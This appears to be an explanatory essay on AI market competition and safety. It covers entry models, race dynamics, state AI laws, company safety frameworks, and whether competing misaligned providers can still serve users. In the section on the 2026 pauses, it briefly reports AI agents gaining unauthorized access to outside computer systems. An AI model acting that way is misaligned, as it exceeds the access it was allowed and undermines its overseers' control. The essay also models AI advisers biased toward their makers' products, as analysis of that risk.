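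Agreement between the two targets matters just as much. If τ<sub>I</sub> stays at 0.25 but the targets move closer together, so that *L*\* falls from 1 to 0.36, the incumbent's remaining loss drops to 0.01 and the entrant needs 760,000 examples instead of 60. In the model, reducing the alignment tax has this effect, so better safety research can make the market harder to enter. The large models that Askell and colleagues tested showed almost no alignment tax on ordinary tasks. If that were true of an incumbent's whole product, its safety constraint would give entrants little help.

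### When the incumbent's data is limited

No company has infinite data, and an incumbent with very little of it gets no handicap from its constraint. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the entrant's requirement first grows in step with the incumbent's dataset, then more slowly, and finally stops growing. Write *G*<sub>I</sub> for the loss that the incumbent could not remove even with unlimited data, (√*L*\* − √τ<sub>I</sub>)². With *L*\* = 1 and constants ignored again, the threshold is:

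- *N*<sub>I</sub>, if the incumbent has fewer than *G*<sub>I</sub><sup>−1/(2ν)</sup> examples;
- (*N*<sub>I</sub>/√*G*<sub>I</sub>)<sup>1/(1+ν)</sup>, if it has between *G*<sub>I</sub><sup>−1/(2ν)</sup> and *G*<sub>I</sub><sup>−1/2−1/ν</sup>;
- *G*<sub>I</sub><sup>−1/ν</sup>, if it has more than that.

With ν = 0.34, the threshold therefore grows as the incumbent's data to the power 1, then 0.75, then 0. For an incumbent with a constraint of 0.81, the changes come at about 870 and 7.6 million examples:

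| Incumbent's data | Data the entrant needs | As a share of the incumbent's |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| 1 million | 170,000 | 17% |
| 10 million | 760,000 | 8% |
| 1 billion | 760,000 | 0.08% |

With 500 examples, most of the incumbent's error comes from having too little data. The conflict between its safety and performance labels adds little, so it learns as fast as if it had labeled everything for performance. With 100,000 examples, the formula starts to fit individual safety labels closely enough to make its other answers worse. The incumbent can prevent this with a larger penalty λ, but that slows learning, so its loss falls as *N*<sup>−0.25</sup> instead of *N*<sup>−0.34</sup>. If the penalty shrank too quickly, the loss would eventually level off at about ten times what was achievable with 90 percent of the labels devoted to performance. With 10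 million examples, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the safety labels, so more data barely helps.

The familiar worry about data is thus right about young markets, where the leading company is still short of data and an entrant has to collect just as much, however lax its own safety constraint is. The entrant gains an advantage only once the incumbent has enough data for the conflict between the incumbent's labels to slow its learning. It's hard to say which situation today's providers are in, because nobody has tested whether language models trained for both safety and performance follow these curves. Jagadeesan and colleagues chose linear regression because it reproduces how language models with a single objective improve with data, and they leave the comparison for two objectives to future work.

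### When the entrant has a safety constraint too

An entrant with no safety constraint is an extreme case, since even a small company would attract attention if its model helped users build weapons. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore also consider an entrant whose constraint is weaker than the incumbent's, again assuming that the incumbent has unlimited data.

The entrant now has its own irreducible loss, *G*<sub>E</sub> = (√*L*\* − √τ<sub>E</sub>)². It can match the incumbent only if the error from its limited data is no larger than the difference between the incumbent's irreducible loss and its own, *D* = *G*<sub>I</sub> − *G*<sub>E</sub>. With *L*\* = 1, the entrant needs about *D*<sup>−1/ν</sup> examples when *D* is larger than √*G*<sub>E</sub>, and about √*G*<sub>E</sub> · *D*<sup>−(1+ν)/ν</sup> when *D* is smaller. With ν = 0.34, the exponents are −2.94 and −3.94, so halving *D* when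 it is already below √*G*<sub>E</sub> multiplies the data needed by about 15.

Suppose the incumbent has a constraint of 0.64 and therefore labels 20 percent of its data for safety. The entrant's position then depends on how much of its own data it has to label for safety:

| Entrant's safety labels | Entrant's constraint, τ<sub>E</sub> | Difference, *D* | Data the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
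| 0% | 1 or more | 0.04 | about 13,000 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.03 | about 100,000 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.0175 | about 1.3 million |
| 18% | 0.67 | 0.0076 | about 40 million |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0 | no finite amount is enough |

Requiring an entrant to be nearly as safe as the incumbent keeps it out almost as effectively as requiring it to be equally safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues add that the exponent might become even steeper when the two firms' safety constraints are very close. That can't happen with ν = 0.34, because the steeper exponent requires a small number of patterns to account for most of what makes an answer right, and their formula for ν would then give a value above 1.

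### Easier entry at the expense of safety

These results show that safety pressure is compatible with a competitive market, but the entrant can get in because it is allowed to be less safe, so the finding is not clearly good news. In slides for a talk on the study, Jagadeesan and colleagues say that this allowance drives the result.

Suppose the incumbent has a constraint of 0.49 and an unconstrained rival has 500 examples. The rival would need 1,200 to compete. A regulator then tightens the incumbent's constraint to 0.25, hoping to halve the safety violation. The rival now needs only 60 examples to match the incumbent, so it enters with a better-performing model. Users are assumed to be alike, so they all switch, and the violation they are exposed to roughly doubles, from 0.49 to 1.

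A real market would react less sharply because some users would stay. Even then, the average violation would return to 0.49 once 32 percent of users had moved to the rival.

The two versions of the study differ in how firmly they draw this conclusion. In 2024, Jagadeesan and colleagues wrote that smaller companies exploit their freedom to commit more safety violations, "which leads to a race to the bottom for safety." In the published version, they write only that this may happen. In both versions, they say that closer scrutiny of dominant companies can encourage entry, and they leave open how regulators should balance competition against safety.

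The model shows only that an entrant can get into the market, not that it can stay there. An entrant that wins most of the market would presumably come under the same scrutiny as the incumbent did, but with less data. It would then lose its users unless it had collected a lot of data in the meantime. The model also has no price competition, so the incumbent can't defend itself by charging less. Users in the model never care about safety for its own sake. If a fair number did, an entrant could try to win them by being safer than the incumbent, and entry would then improve safety.

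The result also depends on the kind of safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect it to extend to privacy and to safety on the most dangerous requests. They don't expect it to hold where one model can satisfy both objectives perfectly, since an incumbent with enough data would then give up nothing. Reliability is close to this case, because users want correct answers anyway. Refusing harmful requests fits the paper's assumptions much better, and so does declining to flatter users, if flattery is part of why they prefer a model.

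### The cost of compliance

A more familiar claim is that safety rules protect incumbents. Lawyers, testing and paperwork cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A rule that costs every provider $5 million a year would take 0.05 percent of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion and 25 percent from one with sales of $20 million. Some entrants will give up, and investors may not fund others. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave money out of their model, so it can't be used to weigh this cost.

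The two claims mostly describe different rules, so they conflict less than they seem to. When a rule applies equally to everybody, entrants pay the fixed cost and also lose the benefit of a weaker constraint. An entrant that used to label 10 percent of its data for safety must now label 20 percent, like the incumbent in the example above, and no finite amount of data is then enough for it to enter the market. The model therefore supports the view that uniform safety rules protect incumbents, even if compliance costs nothing. A rule makes entry easier only if it restricts large companies more than small ones.

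Exempting small companies removes both obstacles, because it spares them the fixed cost and lets them be less safe. Legislators who want competition therefore have a good reason to write size thresholds into safety laws, but those thresholds also create the weakness that worries Jagadeesan and colleagues.

### Where the law draws the line

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that large companies face stricter rules, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 1047, a California bill. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, both before the final version of the paper appeared. The state laws passed since then are a better test of the assumption.

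According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the September 2025 law covers "frontier developers," which have trained or begun training a model with an exceptionally large amount of computing power, and separately defines "large frontier developers," with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the large developers have to write, follow and publish a framework for managing the risks of their models, according to a legislative digest published by CalMatters.

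New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined large developers by their spending on computing power. The law firm guide *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) put the threshold at $100 million. Hochul had signed on the condition that the law would be changed later, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same $500 million threshold.

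The change in New York matters most for well-funded entrants. A startup that has raised $2 billion, spends $300 million of it on computing power and hasn't sold anything yet would have been a large developer under the December version. Under the amended version it is not, although its system may be as dangerous as any incumbent's. The amendment replaced a threshold based on computing power, which roughly tracks what a system can do, with one based on revenue, which tracks commercial success. This moved New York closer to the theoretical model, in which an entrant can train a powerful system under a weaker constraint until it succeeds commercially.

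The startup would still have some duties. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report, whatever their revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York counts a developer as "frontier" if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs roughly $140 million. Even a compliance department costing $5 million a year would add less than 4 percent to that. Companies that train only smaller models have no duties under the law. Compliance costs therefore seem unlikely to keep many entrants out under either state's law.

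That concern is stronger under the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. On the same assumptions, such a training run costs about $14 million, so a $5 million compliance department would add 36 percent. Mandatory audits could raise costs further. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an audit requirement in an earlier draft of SB 53 would start only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. If auditors are scarce and expensive, audits are hardest on small developers.

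The American laws probably don't help entrants much through the other mechanism either. In the model, an entrant benefits when the incumbent has to give up performance. But the two states mainly require companies to disclose what they do about extreme risks. *California SB 53* (2025), in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A provider can refuse to help with attacks on that scale without disappointing many ordinary customers, as long as its model doesn't also refuse innocent requests that look similar. The fines are also small. Morrison Foerster report that New York's amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. For a provider with annual revenue of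 $10 billion, the maximum first fine would be 0.01 percent of revenue.

If large providers do face a stricter constraint, it comes more from publicity than from these laws. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research on how the added scrutiny of joining the S&P 500 stock index can hurt a company's performance. Disclosure rules could strengthen this effect by giving journalists and customers more information to examine, and the framework requirement adds such information only about large developers.

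Entrants' safety records fit the model only loosely. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grading are relatively young, but so is Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and ranked first. Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which belong to two of the world's largest technology groups, also did poorly. The grades are an imperfect test because they are based mostly on company policies, but they suggest that size alone is a poor predictor of a provider's effort on safety.

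Most new AI companies build products on other developers' models instead of training their own frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York doesn't treat companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models as frontier developers. A companion app with 5 million subscribers, each paying $5 a month, would have revenue of $300 million a year, which is below the $500 million threshold even if the company had trained its own model. Making its users dependent on the app, to any degree, would not come close to meeting the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

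For harms like this, the number of users would be a more sensible measure of size than computing power or revenue. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention that the EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users, and that large platforms have faced criticism for encouraging excessive use. They expect their result to apply to these markets too. A new platform could then win users from a restrained incumbent by being harder to stop using, and the extra duties would not apply until it had more than 45 million monthly users.

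## Competition over speed and the pressure to weaken safety commitments

In the entry model, a newcomer needs enough data to match the incumbent, and it makes no difference whether it gets there this year or next. For providers of the most advanced AI models, however, a few months can matter a great deal, and thorough safety testing takes time.

Suppose two providers can each release a new model now or test it for six more months. A provider that releases first takes $3 billion of business from the other. Each early release also creates a risk with an expected cost to the two companies of $4 billion, in addition to the harm to everyone else. They bear this cost equally because a disaster would bring distrust and regulation on both. Releasing early therefore gains a provider $3 billion in business and costs it $2 billion in expected harm, whatever the other does. If both release early, neither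 takes any business from the other, and each is $4 billion worse off than if both had waited. This is an example of the race argument, which holds that when being first is profitable and rivals share the harm, each firm spends less on safety than the firms would choose together.

### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the argument its first widely used mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

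A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

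*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. Similar calculations cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

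The result on information surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it has not held up as a general rule. Teams that learn they are close together will cut corners to win, but *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that teams may compete less if they learn they are far apart. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), later work found that publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners nearly guarantees victory.

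### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

The teams in that model choose their safety level once and learn nothing afterward. A real provider can learn more by testing its product for longer or by watching what happens to a competitor's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds both possibilities and finds that competition can make firms release products too early or too late.

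Two firms can each release an AI technology in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second. Each technology is unsafe with probability λ, and private testing detects an unsafe one with probability β. The similarity between the two technologies' risks is ρ, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe technology, while an unsafe one costs it *L* in liability before it withdraws the product. If only one firm releases in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other firm enters. Firms weight second-period profits by δ.

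Two quantities determine what happens when testing is perfect:

*E*<sub>s</sub> = (1 − λ) − λ*L*

*E*<sub>p</sub> = δ[(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)](*k* − ½)

*E*<sub>s</sub> is the expected one-period profit from releasing an untested technology. *E*<sub>p</sub> is the gain from releasing first, which is the extra market share multiplied by the probability that both technologies are safe. If *E*<sub>s</sub> is negative, the firms would jointly earn the most by waiting, but each will release immediately if *E*<sub>p</sub> is larger than the expected loss.

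With λ = 0.52, *L* = δ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and *k* = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.040 and the gain from being first is 0.043. A firm's total profit is then:

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | 0.245 | 0.268 |
| Firm waits | 0.222 | 0.265 |

Releasing now is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both do it and earn 0.245 instead of 0.265. If the technologies' risks were unrelated, the gain from being first would fall to 0.023. A firm would then release early only if it expected its rival to, because two firms that release together share the initial loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If *k* also fell to 0.55, both firms would wait.

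The first-mover advantage therefore matters a lot. Choi and colleagues attribute it partly to user feedback that improves the model and to personalized assistants that are hard to leave once they have learned a user's habits. If a provider can also get early users attached to its product, *k* rises, and rivals have more incentive to release before they finish testing.

Firms wait too long when a rival's experience is more informative than their own tests. Suppose the technologies have identical risks, tests catch 80 percent of unsafe ones, and λ is 0.59. A firm that releases alone expects to earn 0.066. Its rival learns from the result whether its own product is safe, and expects to earn 0.164 without taking any risk. Neither firm wants to go first, so both wait and earn about 0.099 each, although they would each earn 0.115 if they released together.

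That is too little entry from the firms' point of view, but perhaps not from the public's. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, it is generally best for no firm to release a product in the first period. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, which excludes irreversible disasters.

The values of λ in these examples are high because *L* is set to one period's profit. *E*<sub>s</sub> is negative whenever λ exceeds 1/(1 + *L*), so if liability were 99 times that profit, any risk above 1 percent would make it negative. To make firms' joint interest match society's, liability should equal *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm and *C* the benefit to consumers, both relative to the firm's profit. Even then, each firm would want to move before the other, so Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation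 based on risk.

### More competitors and races nobody should want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how many firms should compete in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the paper, each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

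In the model, a firm expects to be better off if somebody achieves AGI when the market is below a critical size, and worse off when it is above that size. Firms race even in the

second case. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

In a hypothetical race, five equal firms compete for a prize worth $20 billion, with a 70 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $10 billion. Each firm's expected gain is $1.2 billion, a fifth of the prize multiplied by the 30 percent chance of no catastrophe. Its expected loss is $7 billion, for a net of −$5.8 billion. If one firm quits and the probability of catastrophe falls to 68 percent, that firm gives up its chance at the prize and expects −$6.8 billion. All five would prefer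 that nobody raced, but none gains by quitting alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions the "suicide region." It argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. The liability would have to take effect before the disaster, for example through insurance or deposits, because nobody could collect from the company afterward.

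The critical market size also matters for policies that limit computing power. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. UChicago Harris explains that with few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the danger. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market. The researchers suggest that limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain may work better, which is the opposite of what competition authorities usually want.

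### How much the race speeds things up

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put a number on the effect. The study follows three labs through a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger in any month is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>.

Here *h* is the danger of using models of the current capability, *k* is the danger of each further advance, and *S* is accumulated knowledge about safety. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which reduces the danger by 64 percent. Slower development gives *S* more time to grow but also keeps each generation of models in use for longer.

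The racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for the labs themselves, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, without slowing down, would lower the probability only to 53.6 percent.

These figures are illustrative, as Gan stresses. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. In Gan's model, the common rule would nearly halt capability research. Computing power in the model doubles every six months, so halving the share that goes to capability research delays the end of the period by only about four months. Gan's formula implies that stretching the period to 69 months would mean cutting that share from 50 percent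 to about 0.06 percent.

Gan also separates labs' indifference to the danger their speed creates for one another from the contest for commercial leadership, which appears to be the stronger motive for racing. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience for profits and indifference to other labs' losses would explain passing up a reduction of only about 0.0075, so the contest has to explain the rest. But Gan assumes the racing speed and sets the strength of the contest to fit it, so the calculation shows how much commercial leadership must matter if the labs really race that fast while facing that much danger.

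Labs could lose the motive to race if no one could get ahead. Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. But real open-source releases are delayed and incomplete, and they would also give the findings to foreign competitors.

### When rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust to each other, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only if the more advanced firm exceeds the level that safety research can handle.

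A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pace with safety research indefinitely, because either would gain by racing ahead;
- between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and slowing down together can last;
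- above (1 − *g*)α, slowing down together can last, but racing at every stage cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two equally advanced firms that slow down together are each worth 0.40 times their current annual profit, compared with 0.345 if they race. (The time unit is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters.) A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is worth 0.340 times its annual profit, so both firms gain by slowing down together, but either would lose by doing so alone. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which gives companies that want a slower race a commercial reason to fund it.

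Hidden progress makes cooperation harder because a firm that can develop a model in secret for months can build a lead before its rival responds. Openness about capabilities therefore helps cooperation here, whereas it increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The difference is probably that their teams act only once, so learning that a rival is close can tempt a team to cut corners but can't help it respond to a broken promise.

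### The race to the top

Anthropic has popularized a more hopeful account of competition. As the LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes it, a company shows that it can lead in AI development while prioritizing safety. Safety then becomes a way to stand out, so competitors have to improve theirs too. The essay reports that Anthropic's co-founder and chief technology officer considers starting this race to the top core to the company's mission.

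The essay grants that this works for some problems. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, its competitors come under pressure to match it. But ordinary competition already supplies reliability better than other kinds of safety. Precautions that customers can't see do little to attract them, and they slow a company down in a race.

Theory offers some support for a safety-minded leader. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan is less hopeful, finding that when one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and, under some prize structures, may not reinforce its restraint at all. In both models, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize and the danger they see, so neither model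 requires customers to care about safety.

Jensen and colleagues modeled a race in which the more careful firm gets cheaper computing power. This subsidy usually makes the race safer if the firm is much more cautious than its competitor, but often makes it less safe if the firm is only somewhat more cautious. A very large subsidy always makes the race safer in their model, because the firm gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Customers and investors who favor a careful provider presumably have a similar effect. Their support is most useful when the difference in caution is large, but outsiders have trouble judging that difference.

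### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies' own safety policies are a practical test of both accounts. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is close to what the race argument predicts, since one company's carelessness can lower another's standards. It also runs against the race-to-the-top account, in which a careful company is supposed to lead others to raise their standards.

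Fudenberg and Koh's model allows a more favorable reading of OpenAI's clause. In it, two firms can stay at a safe pace because each would start racing if the other did, which discourages both from going first. A promise to stay careful whatever anyone else does would remove that threat. But OpenAI's clause is a poor version of this threat, because it takes effect when a competitor releases a system, by which time the competitor may have been developing it in private for months. Competitors who never cared about OpenAI's safeguards also lose little when OpenAI relaxes them.

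Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Gan's results suggest that such a pledge is hard to keep because a lab that stops alone bears most of the commercial cost while its competitors continue to create most of the danger. The change is still awkward for the idea of a race to the top, because Anthropic popularized that idea and then gave up one of its own strongest commitments.

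It also shows how hard it is to make a convincing commitment of the kind Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have in mind. A policy that a company can rewrite is only a statement of intent, so rivals will discount it. A law or a contract with penalties would be more believable.

The race to the top has arguably had partial success, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had written safety frameworks before California required large developers to publish them. Competition and public pressure may thus be better at getting developers to adopt such frameworks than at stopping them from weakening the strictest commitments.

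### The pauses of 2026 and the call to slow down

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training after AI agents gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. The pauses count against a simple version of the race argument, in which no company would stop while its competitors continued.

The pauses are weaker evidence that companies would accept a lasting slowdown. The incidents had identifiable culprits, so the companies faced much of the blame and legal risk themselves, unlike in a catastrophe that hurts every firm equally. A pause also sets a lab back less than its length suggests if the lab keeps adding computing power in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is high enough, a leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never does. The pauses fit that case too, which would mean the companies had become more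 worried. Their behavior alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

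Such statements can be both sincere and self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company can therefore lobby for a limit on speed while racing as fast as it can until one exists.

Critics of the proposal, including Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The entry model supports part of that concern, since a newcomer gains nothing from rules that apply equally to everyone. Gan's model does not resolve the concern, because the 69-month rule is the one that benefits the three labs most, and the calculation leaves out consumers, who would wait longer for better products, and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

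On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed their first joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Audits could reduce the danger by making the companies do more safety work, but each company would still gain as much from getting ahead of the others.

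## Whether rivalry among misaligned providers can protect the user

The White House accord relies on providers jointly restraining themselves. On a more hopeful view, users might be safe without such an agreement, because a rival can expose a provider that misleads them. Courts work partly this way, since a judge may learn the truth by hearing a prosecutor and a defense lawyer who want opposite verdicts.

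In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026, first circulated in September 2025) model competition among AI providers, none of which shares the user's goals. They find that, under certain conditions, competition in this model serves her nearly as well as a provider that shared her goals completely.

### Biases that cancel out

The user has to choose an action *a*, such as a medical treatment, without knowing all the relevant facts *y*. Her utility, *u*(*a*, *y*), measures how well the choice turns out for her on a scale from 0 to 1. Each provider *i* has information she lacks and a utility of its own, *U*<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *y*), which also depends on what she does. Market alignment holds with error ε if there are weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>k</sub>, none of them negative and together equal to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

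−ε ≤ *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*U*<sub>k</sub>(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. With ε = 0, some weighted average of the providers' goals matches the user's goal exactly, apart from a constant that affects nobody's choices. Nobody has to calculate this average.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI models come from drug companies. Suppose each model values the patient's health but adds a bonus *b* for its own company's drug. If there are *k* companies and every possible treatment is one company's drug, the average of the models' values adds *b*/*k* to every treatment, and the constant removes it. If some patients need only rest, the average adds *b*/*k* to every drug but nothing to rest. This leaves an error of *b*/(2*k*), which shrinks as more companies take part.

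Market alignment could also arise from random mistakes. Suppose every provider tries to build a model with the user's goals but makes independent random errors, which average out across providers. With *m* actions and *s* states, the condition then holds with probability at least 1 − δ if there are more than ln(2*ms*/δ)/(2ε²) providers. For 10 actions, 100 states, an error (ε) of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 530 providers. Fewer may be enough, since the formula covers the worst case, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. They also use similar data and methods, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

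### What competition guarantees

The game extends Bayesian persuasion, a standard model of how an informed party decides what to reveal to somebody who then acts. It has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to how its model will respond in any conversation.
2. The user learns how each model behaves and decides how to question them.
3. She talks to each model separately.
4. She chooses an action, and everyone receives their utility.

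In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own model while the others keep theirs. Collina and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε. They assume that a perfectly aligned provider could lead her to her best action, for example by revealing everything it knows. The proof is short:

1. Suppose one provider switched to the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. The user would learn her best action and take it, whichever provider had switched.
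2. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this switch, so each one's utility is at least as high without it.
3. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore also at least as high without it.
4. Apart from the constant, that average is always within ε of the user's own utility, so she can be at most 2ε worse off in equilibrium than after the switch.

For the doctor, 2ε is *b*/*k*. If the bonus is 0.2, she can lose up to 0.1 with two companies and 0.02 with ten.

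The second step requires providers to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty person, 1 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. The defense lawyer gets 2 when an innocent person goes free, 1 when a guilty one does and 0 for a conviction. The judge's utility is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defense lawyer's, so their biases cancel out.

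If each lawyer thinks he is the judge's only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because she would convict everyone anyway. The defense lawyer vouches for all innocent clients and half of the guilty ones, which leaves her just unsure enough to acquit. She averages 5/3 instead of 2, even though she listens to both. Once the prosecutor knows what his opponent is doing, he can raise his own average from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the evidence. Hearing several biased advisers is therefore not enough unless they also compete.

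Another theorem covers a less rational user, who reports her honest estimates in each round and picks better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. It requires that her information and the providers' overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The guarantee is very weak in practice. With two possible actions and perfect market alignment, the paper's formula requires more than 10<sup>22</sup> rounds of conversation to ensure that she loses no more than 0.3. Real conversations may go far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

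In the theorem closest to how people buy AI, the user evaluates every model and then uses only the best one. She again loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned provider, and the proof no longer assumes that such a provider could lead her to her best action. The result still requires providers to care about what she does after she picks a rival. A drug company does, because it loses a sale when the doctor prescribes something else.

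### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can match a user better than any single model. They had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent providers. The best weighted average of the providers' scores had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single provider. In a second test, which used real viewers' average movie ratings to represent the user, the reduction was about 71 percent. In the movie test, weighting all providers equally did worse than using the best single provider, so the providers' biases didn't cancel by themselves.

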